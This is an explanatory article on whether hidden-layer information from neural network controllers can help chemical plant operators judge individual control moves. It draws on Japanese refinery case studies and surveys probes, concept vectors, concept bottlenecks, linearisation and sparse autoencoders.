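# Explaining neural network control decisions to plant operators with information from hidden layers

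## What must an operator judge when a neural network controls a plant?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by training the network on examples instead of writing rules by hand, as in older methods. Chemical plants and refineries use neural networks and related trained models to detect faults, recommend changes in how the plant runs and, in a few places, move the valves. The control-room staff, called operators, remain responsible for the process. When a valve moves unexpectedly, they must decide whether to accept the move or override it, but the network outputs only a number, without reasons.

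Looking inside the network might help operators. A neural network turns measurements into a command by computing intermediate numbers in its hidden layers, and these numbers contain some information about how it arrived at the command. Whether an operator could use this information to judge a particular decision is a question for control engineering and for explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. The answer depends on what the operator has to judge, which depends on where the network is used in the plant.

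### The layers of plant control

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The component with the lower boiling point leaves mostly as vapour at the top, and the rest collects at the bottom. Sensors measure temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level, and the staff choose a target value, called the set point, for each quantity that matters. A controller compares the measurement with the set point and moves a valve to reduce the difference.

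Most such controllers use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a rule about a century old. Write $e(t)$ for the gap between set point and measurement at time $t$. The signal to the valve is then

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The $K_P$ term responds to the current gap, the $K_I$ term to the gap accumulated over time, and the $K_D$ term to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop. A PID loop usually ties one measurement to one valve. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2022) notes that PID loops perform poorly when several disturbances arrive together or the set point keeps changing.

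Model predictive control (MPC) works one level up and handles many measurements and valves at once. At each step, an MPC program uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of moves. It picks the best-scoring sequence that keeps the plant inside its limits, sends out only the first move (usually as new set points for the PID loops), and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Because engineers wrote down the model, the score and the limits, they can work out afterwards why the program made a given move. The industry classes MPC as advanced process control (APC). Yokogawa lists rapid vaporisation, major changes in the composition of the raw material, and changes in the machinery as the weak spots of APC.

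All of this runs on the distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that also supplies the operators' screens. An alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a limit, and the operator decides how to respond. An interlock, which is separate from the controller, blocks or stops an unsafe operation whatever the controller commands. Emergency shutdown devices back up the interlocks.

A trained model can operate at several levels of this arrangement. Yokogawa classifies the AI used in plant control by its output. Some models set the valve position directly. Others enter set points for existing PID or APC loops, as an operator otherwise would, and others only propose set points to the operator. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes Yokogawa's own controller as running on a separate station above the DCS and exchanging data with it. The plant's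 existing interlocks stay in force beneath it.

### Diagnosing, advising and acting

Plants give trained models three jobs that are easy to run together: diagnosing a fault, advising on a control move, and making the move.

According to Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), the vast majority of industrial AI is used for diagnosis, or "problem analysis". These models detect anomalies, predict quality or look for causes, generally to support a human decision. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), published by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, collects cases that Japanese companies worked through under a government guideline, including two of this kind. In one, from the engineering firm Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil, a model learns to predict what a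 sensor should read from the rest of the plant's data. The operator receives signs of abnormality and the part of the process they affect, then decides whether to change the operation or have the equipment checked. In the other, from the engineering firm JGC, a model predicts pipe corrosion and must also output the variables and values behind an abnormal prediction. JGC counts naming the wrong variable as a separate error, which must be kept to a minimum.

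In advisory mode, the model recommends a control move and the operator decides whether to apply it, whereas in closed loop the output goes straight to the plant. Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan said in the Chemical Processing podcast *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that the push a couple of years earlier had been toward advisory mode. He said customers had grown more comfortable with it and the industry was now moving into closed loop.

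Success at diagnosis is weak evidence of success at control. An operator can check a diagnosis, for example by inspecting a pump for a worn bearing. A control move is only better or worse than alternatives the plant never ran, so even afterwards it may be hard to tell whether the move was a good one. An operator can also check a diagnosis before acting on it, whereas in closed loop the valve has already moved by the time anyone looks.

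### Two controllers in Japan

Companies had no settled way to show that an AI component was reliable enough to install, so the economy ministry, the health and labour ministry and the fire agency issued *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) through the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. One plant owner told the council that it would entrust only non-critical facilities to AI. Under the guideline, companies set requirements for the whole system and then for the trained component, treating safety and productivity separately. Two of the council's practical examples, both titled "optimization of operation", apply this to running a plant and divide the work between model and operator quite differently.

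The oil company ENEOS and the Tokyo software firm Preferred Networks described a closed-loop system in which a model uses process data to compute operating parameters that balance production against energy use, which are applied directly to the plant. Operators still monitor the plant, and the interlocks and safety valves remain. For safety, the companies required that the model's output stay within the allowable safe operating range and that the system indicate whether the plant is inside or outside the trained range, meaning the conditions that the training data cover well enough to rely on the model. Outside that range, the output should be "this is an unknown field". Because the indicator could itself be wrong, the companies also required a limit on how often it shows "inside" when the plant is really outside, but the summary gives neither a number for that limit nor a measured rate.

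Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR described an advisory system for a distillation column. PID and MPC already controlled much of the plant, but some processes were so prone to disturbance that operators still ran them by hand. The model computed energy-saving values within safe limits, and an operator judged from experience whether each value was appropriate before using it. The safety requirements cover the output range and stability under varied conditions. They don't include an "unknown field" signal, so the operator apparently had to notice unfamiliar conditions. Neither case requires the system to give reasons for a control move, although both diagnosis cases require some account of the cause.

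In December 2021, ENEOS and Preferred Networks announced that an AI system had autonomously run a unit at the Kawasaki refinery for two days. The unit extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and the system monitored 25 factors and adjusted 12 valves (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant*, 2021). Continuous operation began in January 2023, with 363 sensors, 13 key factors and 9 valves (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System*, 2023). Autonomous operation of the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, which does the first separation of crude oil, followed a year later. ENEOS (2024) lists 930 sensors, 24 factors and 13 valves for that unit and claims that the system runs it more stably and efficiently than manual operation does, including while the unit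 switches from one crude to another.

The status of AI control at Kawasaki in 2026 is less clear. An undated company page, ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes both units as in regular AI operation. ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group*, an interview from February 2026, describes the crude unit as a past achievement but doesn't mention its current status. The interview also gives a plan to reach nine refineries by fiscal 2026, but that plan is for maintenance systems, not the controller.

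The Yokogawa system has a fuller record. The column is in Yokkaichi and also makes butadiene, from a mixture of substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to hold the liquid level steady with two valves while using as much waste heat and as little steam as they could, and changes in the weather kept disturbing the balance. Gopalakrishnan recalled that they adjusted the controls every 10 to 15 minutes. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the system moved from advice to control. The model first learned on a simulator. Operators then typed its valve values into the DCS themselves, and Yokogawa lists veteran operators' satisfaction with the model's instructions as one of the checks at that stage. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model controlled the valves directly for 840 hours. JSR's rubber business then became ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa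 (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of operation. Yokogawa reported that product quality had been stable throughout and that steam use was 40 percent lower than under manual control. In December 2025 Gopalakrishnan said that the customer had been running the controller for close to three years. All these results come from the companies that built or bought the systems.

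A member of the production team told Yokogawa that during the 35 days, operators rang his mobile phone several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Stopping was always possible because the plant had its safety instrumentation and could go back to normal DCS operation, which for these valves presumably meant working them by hand again. But the callers lacked a way to judge whether an odd move was good or bad. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the controller's benefits but does not describe what the explanation consists of or who sees it.

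### Are these neural networks?

The Yokkaichi controller very probably does not use a neural network. Its algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using a reward for good results. Kernel methods compute an output from how closely the present situation resembles stored reference situations. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui, Kanokogi and colleagues (2020) present a sister algorithm and state that it relies on a kernel approximation to handle the large number of measurements. Donepudi and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and a subsidiary, contrast FKDPP with deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. They argue that Deep Q-Networks, a well-known method of reinforcement learning with a neural network, need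 too many trials for a real process, while FKDPP learned stable control in simulation in about 30. Their current service does use deep learning to build a simulator from two years of plant data, and the controller then trains on that simulator.

The Kawasaki controller could be a neural network, but the companies' announcements don't state which kind of model they chose. The 2021 example classes it as supervised regression, meaning that it learns from past examples to predict a number. Preferred Networks says that it predicts future sensor values and the valve operations needed, from past data supplemented with simulated data. Several kinds of model can do that, including neural networks.

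So neither case is evidence that hidden-layer information helps operators. Both are still good evidence of what the job is like, because an operator who sees a valve move unexpectedly faces the same problem whatever mathematics produced the movement.

### Four questions about one decision

Decision quality means how good a particular output is for the plant at that moment, which is different from the model's average accuracy. A good record comes from conditions the plant has already been through, so it is a much weaker guide in new conditions, when the operator most needs to decide. This applies even at Yokkaichi, where one of the staff, understandably after a long stretch of good product, told Yokogawa that the current model's reliability was 100 percent.

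It helps to split the judgement into four questions:

- Is the plant within the trained range?
- Has the network read the plant's state correctly?
- Are the consequences of the move safe?
- Was a better move available?

Even if nobody changes a model, maintenance can take the plant outside the range the model was trained on. Work on valves, pipes and heat exchangers leaves the plant slightly different from the one in the training data. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same control model stayed in use at Yokkaichi after modifications during a routine shutdown, but it reported in a later case study that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, after the shutdown. The two accounts may describe different shutdowns. If the 2023 announcement is right, the model tolerated those modifications, but that doesn't show it would tolerate the next ones.

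A network can misread a plant's state even when the plant is operating well inside the trained range. For example, if a thermometer drifts and shows a column as slightly cold, the network adds steam that the column doesn't need. The reading doesn't look unusual, because slightly cold columns are common in the training data. The network can also misread the state when the sensors are right, if it loses some of their information before the output.

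Interlocks prevent the worst consequences of a bad move, but a move can waste a day's product without coming close to triggering one. A forecast helps more in such cases. Preferred Networks published a chart from the 2021 trial showing two lines for one product property. The value the system predicted if nobody intervened exceeded the upper limit, while the value with the system's adjustments stayed within bounds. An operator who sees both lines knows what the move is for and can check within the hour whether it is working. But the same system produces both the forecast and the move, so an error in its model of the plant may make both wrong.

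The question about a better move is the one where operators' experience can mislead them. At Yokkaichi the controller handled two valves at once, made movements that the staff say no human would have thought of, and used far less steam. Operators can't tell from a move's unfamiliarity alone whether it is an improvement or a mistake. Vetoing every unfamiliar move would have lost the steam saving, but an operator who learned from that success to welcome such moves would be poorly prepared when one was a mistake.

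### A controller small enough to work by hand

A made-up controller shows what a hidden layer could add. It adjusts the steam valve of a distillation column based on the deviations of temperature ($x_1$), feed flow ($x_2$) and pressure ($x_3$) from their usual values. These inputs vary independently in the training data, and each is scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $x_1 = -1$ means the temperature is one standard deviation below average.

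A hidden layer is a layer of a network between its inputs and its output. This network has one, with three units, and each unit produces a number called its activation:

$$h_1 = \max(0, -x_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \qquad h_3 = \max(0, x_3)$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Thus $h_1$ measures how far the column is too cold and stays at zero when it is warm, $h_2$ measures excess feed, and $h_3$ measures excess pressure. The output is the change in the opening of the steam valve, in percentage points:

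$$\text{change} = 2h_1 + 2h_2 - 2h_3$$

A cold column or extra feed calls for more steam, and high pressure calls for less. Here are four states of the plant.

| State | Inputs ($x_1, x_2, x_3$) | Activations ($h_1, h_2, h_3$) | Sum | Change in valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 + 0 − 0 | +2% |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 2 − 0 | +2% |
| C | (−4, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 3) | 8 + 0 − 6 | +2% |
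| D | (−1, −6, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 + 0 − 0 | +2% |

On a screen that shows only the command, all four look the same: open the steam valve by two points.

States A and B are both ordinary, but their activations differ. In A the network is adding steam because the column is cold, and in B because more feed is coming in. An operator who suspects the thermometer therefore has reason to question the added steam in A but not in B.

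In C, two large contributions mostly cancel, leaving a small command. The extremely low temperature reading contributes +8, and the very high pressure contributes −6. If the inputs follow a bell curve, readings at least this extreme on both occur about once in 23 million. An error of 10 percent in the temperature deviation would shift the command by 0.8 points here, compared with 0.2 in A. In a real column, the boiling temperature of a given mixture rises with pressure, so a very low temperature reading alongside a very high pressure may well mean a broken sensor or an unusual mixture. None of this is visible in the output, but activations of 4 and 3 together are far from anything common in training, so a check that compared them with the training data could flag the decision.

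In state D, the feed has fallen to six standard deviations below average. On the same bell-curve assumption, a reading that low would occur about once in a billion. More steam is now a bad idea, because with so little liquid arriving it may boil away what is left at the bottom of the column. But $h_2$ responds only to excess feed, so it is zero at $x_2 = -6$, just as it is at $x_2 = 0$, and the activations in D are identical to those in A. Any method that uses only this hidden layer must therefore give the same result for both states. The feed-flow reading itself shows the problem at once, and an ordinary low-flow alarm would catch it.

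Networks used in practice have many more units, and each usually mixes many inputs, so some other unit might well register the missing feed, but this is not guaranteed. Training keeps the information that helped to produce good outputs on the training data. If the feed never collapsed in those data, a unit that responds to a collapse would not have improved the outputs.

The toy controller also has no activation that represents the temperature ten minutes from now, or the effect of using a little more waste heat instead of the steam. To judge whether the consequences are safe and whether a better move was available, its operator would need a forecast from a process model or would have to rely on experience with the column.

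## Can the contents of hidden layers be put into plant terms?

The toy controller's three hidden units are easy to understand because each has a one-line formula and a physical meaning. Training rarely produces units like these, because it only adjusts a network's weights and doesn't assign meanings to its units. An operator who looked at the hidden layer of a working controller would see a list of perhaps 64 numbers, such as 0.00, 1.37 and 0.88, without names or units of measurement.

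Engineers could try to name the units by watching when each one is active, but many units respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual explanation, a hypothesis called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more quantities than it has units by giving each quantity a direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, instead of its own unit. One unit might then have a high value either when a column is cold or when the feed contains more of the heavy component, and the operator could not tell which from that value alone.

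A table of unit meanings also applies to only one trained network and may no longer hold after retraining. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 64 units therefore has about $10^{89}$ equivalent orderings, and training arrives at one of them by chance. The number of active units can change too. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports on agents trained to play the video game Pong through a layer of 64 units, with the image-processing layers before it frozen at random values. Three runs with the same set-up ended with 5, 7 and 11 active units. The run with 5 levelled off at a score of +14, while the others reached +18.4 and +18.7. Networks whose image layers could also learn used 55 to 64 units, so the very small counts come from an unusual set-up.

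### Heatmaps and maps of plant states

The simplest display shows activations as colours. *Comparative analysis of deep learning and tree-based models in power demand prediction* (Yang, Gül and Chen, 2025) trained three kinds of recurrent network to forecast a townhouse's electricity demand an hour ahead. Recurrent networks carry activations forward from one time step to the next. The paper's heatmaps of these activations have 24 hourly steps on one axis and the hidden units on the other. In the first layer, unit 60 was bright throughout in one network but unremarkable in the other two.

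Yang and colleagues interpret a unit's brightness in the heatmap as its influence on the forecast, but influence also depends on the weights that carry the unit's activation onward. A bright unit with outgoing weights near zero has almost no effect. A unit that stays bright whatever the input acts as a fixed offset, so it can't explain why this hour's forecast differs from the last one. They concede that the heatmap doesn't show which input features a bright unit stands for. An engineer might use the heatmap for debugging, but an operator would learn very little from it.

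Another kind of picture ignores individual units and shows which plant states give similar activations. Each state is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units, and a program flattens that space onto a page. A common method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). For states $i$ and $j$ with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, it first computes how likely $i$ would be to pick $j$ as a neighbour:

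$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The program chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each state, so that every state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It averages the similarity of $i$ to $j$ and of $j$ to $i$, then divides by the number of states to get $p_{ij}$. It then scatters points $y_i$ on a plane, computes a similar quantity $q_{ij}$ from the distances between them, and keeps moving the points to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

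The penalty is large when close neighbours land far apart on the map and small when distant states land near each other, so a tight group usually reflects similar activations. The gap between two groups is a much less reliable measure of how different their activations are. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts, the size of a group does not show how varied its states are. The axes have no units, and a rerun may put the same group in a different part of the map.

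Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, drew such maps to diagnose nuclear reactor accidents. They simulated 356 coolant leaks, each with 38 measurements over 100 seconds, and trained a network to compress each record and rebuild it. The original records formed groups on a t-SNE map. These groups vanished after the researchers added noise and blanked out 30 percent of the data, but about five groups reappeared when they mapped the network's compressed version of the damaged records, so the network had recovered something real about the accidents. However, they trained it on all 356 events and tested it on the same events with fresh noise, so the results don't show where a new kind of accident would fall on the map.

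*Graph learning for particle accelerator operations* (Wang, Tennant and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct proposal to put a map in front of operators. It covers the injector of an electron accelerator at the Jefferson laboratory in Virginia, where operators tune magnets largely by trial and error. Its neural network compresses 393 values from 207 elements of the machine, including magnet settings and beam monitor readings. The network was trained first to distinguish 5,827 unlabelled configurations from scrambled copies, and then on configurations that experts had labelled, 354 good and 254 bad. It correctly classified 96.8 percent of the labelled examples held back from training, compared with 85.1 percent for a plain network that did not use the connections between elements.

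Wang and colleagues then flattened the compressed values with UMAP, a method that, like t-SNE, tries to preserve neighbourhoods, and outlined the good and bad regions. Of 353 hourly configurations from January 2022, 75 percent fell in the good region, and an expert who examined those in the bad region agreed that they were poor. This is encouraging, but the unlabelled training data ran from October 2021 to early February 2022 and so included the same month. Operators are meant to watch a dot move toward or away from the good region as they tune, but this is still future work, as is a list of the elements that account for the difference between two points. Without that list, an operator who sees the dot moving away from the good region still doesn't know which magnet to change. The network also only classifies configurations and doesn't choose settings, so the study doesn't show what a map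 of a controller's hidden layer would look like.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that estimates a named quantity from activations, so its output can carry a label such as "bottom composition". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as any lightweight function from a hidden layer to a target property. In the linear case,

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight per unit, and $b$ is a constant. Engineers run the finished network over recorded plant states and store each $h$ beside the true value $y$, taken perhaps from a laboratory sample or a simulator. They choose $w$ and $b$ to make the squared errors small, leaving the network itself untouched, and then test the probe on states they held back. The usual score is

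$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a probe that does no better than the average $\bar{y}$. Because a probe mixes all the units, it doesn't matter if a single unit responds to several things. After retraining, engineers need to fit a new $w$ and $b$, but the label on the screen can stay the same.

A probe can score well and still mislead operators. Suppose the only unit that responds to the temperature deviation $x$ is the toy controller's cold-column unit, $h = \max(0,-x)$. If $x$ follows a bell curve, the best linear probe is $\hat{x} = 0.59 - 1.47h$, with an $R^2$ of 0.73. But the activation is zero for every warm column, so the probe gives 0.59 whether the column is slightly warm or four standard deviations too hot. An operator who relied on that number would miss the hot columns that matter most.

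Work on simulated control tasks offers some better practices. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026), one linear probe estimates 24 physical quantities, including body orientations, velocities and height, from a network's representation of a short video clip, and another estimates the six-part action that the agent took. Both scores are averages of $R^2$, however, and an average over 24 quantities can hide one that the probe estimates poorly. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which probes networks that predict how a simulated environment will change, reports errors in degrees and centimetres. It also keeps each run of the simulator entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Plant data need the same kind of split, because two readings a minute apart are nearly identical, and testing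 a probe on the second after training it on the first shows little about how it would perform on new data.

A probe also needs data from outside normal operation. A good controller keeps the plant close to its set points, so its own records contain few disturbances. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) shows how testing probes on such a narrow range of data can mislead. Its agents learned from rewards in artificial worlds with a hidden state. Linear probes tested on states the agents visited showed 106 worlds in which the agent had failed to capture enough of the hidden state. When the probes were tested on a broader set of states, 102 of those failures remained and ten more appeared, in worlds where the earlier results had been too favorable. In one partial success, the recovered share of the hidden state fell from 0.48 to 0.26. For a chemical plant, the broader set would probably have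 to come from a simulator.

A more flexible probe, such as one that is itself a neural network, might take temperature and flow from the hidden layer and compute a heat balance that the controller never computed. Engineers can check for this with a control task, in which they give each recurring situation, such as each feed recipe, an arbitrary number and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The numbers have nothing to do with how the controller works, so if the probe predicts them well on held-back data, it is flexible enough to memorise, and its success on the real quantity is weak evidence about the network. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* uses a simpler check, in which a probe of the same design is trained on shuffled targets and its error serves as the baseline for a probe with no real relationship to learn. Fitting a probe directly to the sensor readings is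 also useful, because if it works just as well, the information was already available in the network's inputs.

Operators would most naturally use a probe to check whether the network represents the plant's state correctly. If three thermometers show 85 °C and a well-tested probe gives 78 °C, the network has probably lost or distorted the temperature on the way to its output. But if the network's only thermometer has drifted, the probe will most likely repeat the drifted value, because the hidden layer has no other source for the temperature.

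### Concept vectors and concept bottlenecks

Some of what operators talk about is a condition instead of a number. A column "floods" when rising vapour holds up the liquid that should run down through it. To find such a condition in a network, engineers can use a concept activation vector, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. They collect examples with the condition and examples without it, run both sets through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate the two clouds of activations. The vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the dividing surface, pointing toward the flooded examples. The slope of the output along that direction,

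$$S = \nabla_h\, \text{output}(h)\cdot v$$

shows whether the output would rise or fall if the activations moved a little toward "flooding".

The original method, TCAV, calculates the share of inputs in a class for which $S$ is positive. This share describes how a network behaves in general, so it is less useful to an operator looking at one valve. For a controller, an engineer could compute $S$ for the present state alone, though this would need its own validation.

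The closest application to plant equipment is fault diagnosis. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) simulates vibration patterns that specialists recognise and finds a vector for each in a network that detects bearing faults from raw vibration. Simulation makes up for the shortage of labelled examples, but the method still assumes that a flat surface in activation space can separate examples of a concept from other examples. Plant conditions are often trends, such as "level rising for ten minutes". *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) extends concept vectors to windows of time, which would suit such conditions.

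These vectors can be unstable. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds that vectors for the same concept in different layers may have different effects, and that vectors for different concepts may be entangled. Entanglement seems very likely in a plant. If flooding nearly always came with high pressure in the examples, the flooding vector marks some blend of the two. The vectors also depend on which examples happen to be chosen. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats them as random quantities and points out that the all-or-nothing counting in the original score can give it a large variance. Averaging over many vectors reduces this variance but takes more computation.

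Probes and concept vectors are applied to a network after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model has the named concepts built in. The network first estimates concepts such as "flooding", "fouled heat exchanger" and "light feed", then computes its output from those estimates alone. An operator can correct a wrong estimate and see how the output changes, which a probe doesn't allow. Concepts can also describe behavior over time. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024) describes an anomaly detector for sensor data whose concepts are logical formulas built from terms like "eventually" and "until".

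A concept bottleneck should in theory reduce accuracy, because a command that depends on anything missing from the list of concepts can only get worse. Several studies nevertheless report little or no loss. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) predicts the remaining life of components, using the ways they degrade as concepts. Its best variants equalled or beat ordinary networks, even with few concepts. These variants were a hybrid model, which its designers describe as not fully interpretable, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers. In *Prism* (2026), adding a bottleneck to an agent that plays the board game Go had no measurable effect on its playing strength.

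Leakage may partly explain such good results. Training rewards a network for good output as well as for correct concepts, and a concept score between 0 and 1 can carry other information. Suppose a controller would perform better if it used the cooling-water temperature, but has no concept for it. It could add a few hundredths to the "flooding" score on hot days, and the later layers could use that. The operator would see 0.12 instead of 0.08 and have no reason to suspect that the difference encodes the water temperature. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary testing can easily miss it.

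*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as surplus accuracy,

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_f - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\, 0)$$

where $\text{ACC}_f$ is the accuracy of the model and $\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the best that any predictor could do from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 85 percent and the model reaches 90, at least five points came from somewhere else. Operators would notice leakage mainly when a correction backfires. Someone who sees that the column is definitely not flooding sets the score to 0, which also erases the hidden weather signal, and the command gets worse although the concept is now right. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), such poor results after correction always indicate leakage, but good results don't rule it out.

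A strict remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it on, as in the hard bottleneck described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). This lowers accuracy again if the list of concepts is incomplete. The same paper reports that concept embedding models, which did so well at predicting remaining life, tend to leak more because their representations are richer.

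*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that no real list of concepts is complete and that a model needs some leakage to be accurate. Corrections can still work if they leave the leaked information in place and if the information about each concept stays in its own part of the representation. That is a fair answer for someone who mainly wants accurate outputs and working corrections, but leakage is still a problem for an operator who wants to know why a valve moved, because part of the reason lies in numbers that no concept on the screen describes. It probably makes sense to add concepts to the list, since *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that leakage is more likely when the concepts don't fully describe the task. Decades of operating manuals already name most of the conditions that matter, though labelling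 the historical data with those names is expensive.

### Linearising a network around an operating point

Control engineers seldom analyse a nonlinear plant all at once. They pick an operating point and replace the plant with a linear approximation that holds for small deviations. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies this habit to the network. Around a given input $x^*$,

$$\delta h \approx B\,\delta x, \qquad \delta y \approx C\,\delta h$$

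where $B$ shows how far each hidden unit moves when an input changes slightly, and $C$ shows how far the output moves when a unit changes slightly.

Moon forms two matrices from these, both familiar from control theory. In the controllability Gramian $W_C = BB^\top$, each diagonal entry measures how easily the inputs can move one unit. In the observability Gramian $W_O = C^\top C$, each diagonal entry measures how strongly one unit moves the output. The square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_C W_O$, called Hankel singular values, rank combinations of units by how much they carry from input to output. Moon then uses the eigenvectors to compute an importance score for each unit.

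In Moon's smaller example, with one input, one output and two hidden layers of two units, $B \approx (0.740, -0.238, 0.464, 0.073)$ and $C \approx (0, 0, 0.689, -0.438)$, and the single Hankel value is 0.288. Multiplying directly gives

$$CB = 0.689\times0.464 - 0.438\times0.073 \approx 0.288$$

which is just the slope of the output with respect to the input. The agreement isn't a coincidence. The nonzero eigenvalues of $BB^\top C^\top C$ are always those of $(CB)^\top(CB)$, and $CB$ is the ordinary derivative of output with respect to input. So an engineer could find the Hankel values by nudging the inputs and watching the output, without opening the hidden layer.

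The hidden layer adds the ranking of units, but the example is less convincing on this point. With a single input, the eigenvector is $B$ scaled to length one, so the score ranks units by how strongly they respond to the input and ignores their effect on the output. The last unit lowers the slope by 0.032, about 11 percent of the total, yet Moon scores it at 0.002 and calls it almost irrelevant to the dominant pathway.

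The method is more useful for showing how a network's behaviour changes between operating points. In Moon's second example, with two inputs and two outputs, moving the inputs from (0.3, −0.2) to (−2, −2) pushed many units into the flat part of their response, and the leading Hankel value fell from 0.198 to 0.060. An operator would recognise this as a loss of gain, because the controller still sends commands but they respond about a third as strongly to the process. That could help explain why a controller seems sluggish in unusual conditions. It is not enough to judge one large move, because the approximation holds only for small changes and does not account for time, whereas a column may take an hour to respond. Moon also worked with two tiny networks, whose weights the paper lists, and connected neither to a plant.

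### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only what an engineer thought to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, which splits the network into parts first and works out their roles afterwards. The best-known tool for the splitting is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that takes the activations $h$ of one layer, turns them into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training minimises

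$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and the second penalises many active entries. If the superposition account is right, each entry of $z$, called a feature, may match one quantity, whereas each original unit mixed several.

Recent work applies this to robots. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the policy's activations from 500 attempts at tasks, to find features associated with success or failure. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) has a similar aim, and explains that such policies spread a single quantity, like the action of the gripper, over several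 units.

The features still come without names, so somebody has to look at the situations that switch a feature on and decide what they have in common. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks this step for a game-playing agent by computing precision, $P(c=1 \mid z_j > 0)$, the share of moments with feature $j$ on in which concept $c$ holds. A feature with 95 percent precision for "flooding" would be worth naming, but precision doesn't measure how many floods the feature missed, and for an operator missed floods are more dangerous than false alarms. Some features may also be artefacts of the training, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes a statistical test to limit how many false ones an analyst accepts.

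A small controller may not need sparse autoencoders. The usual argument for them applies to networks that represent far more quantities than they have units, and a network that sets two valves from 30 measurements may not do this. If engineers already know the dozen conditions they care about, probes require fewer resources and are easier to test.

### Information present and information used

A hidden layer can contain a quantity that has no effect on the network's output. If the toy controller had a fourth unit that registered the outdoor temperature but had an output weight of zero, a probe would read the temperature from it almost perfectly. A screen might then list "outdoor temperature" beside the valve command, although the temperature had no effect on the command. A probe can also read a quantity through something correlated with it. If flooding usually comes with high pressure, a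 probe for flooding may work quite well in a network that responds only to pressure.

To find out whether the network uses a quantity, engineers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly. They can set a unit to zero, but it is better to replace its value with one from another real plant state, because zero may never occur in operation. If the command changes as it would for a real flood, there is much stronger evidence that the network uses this information.

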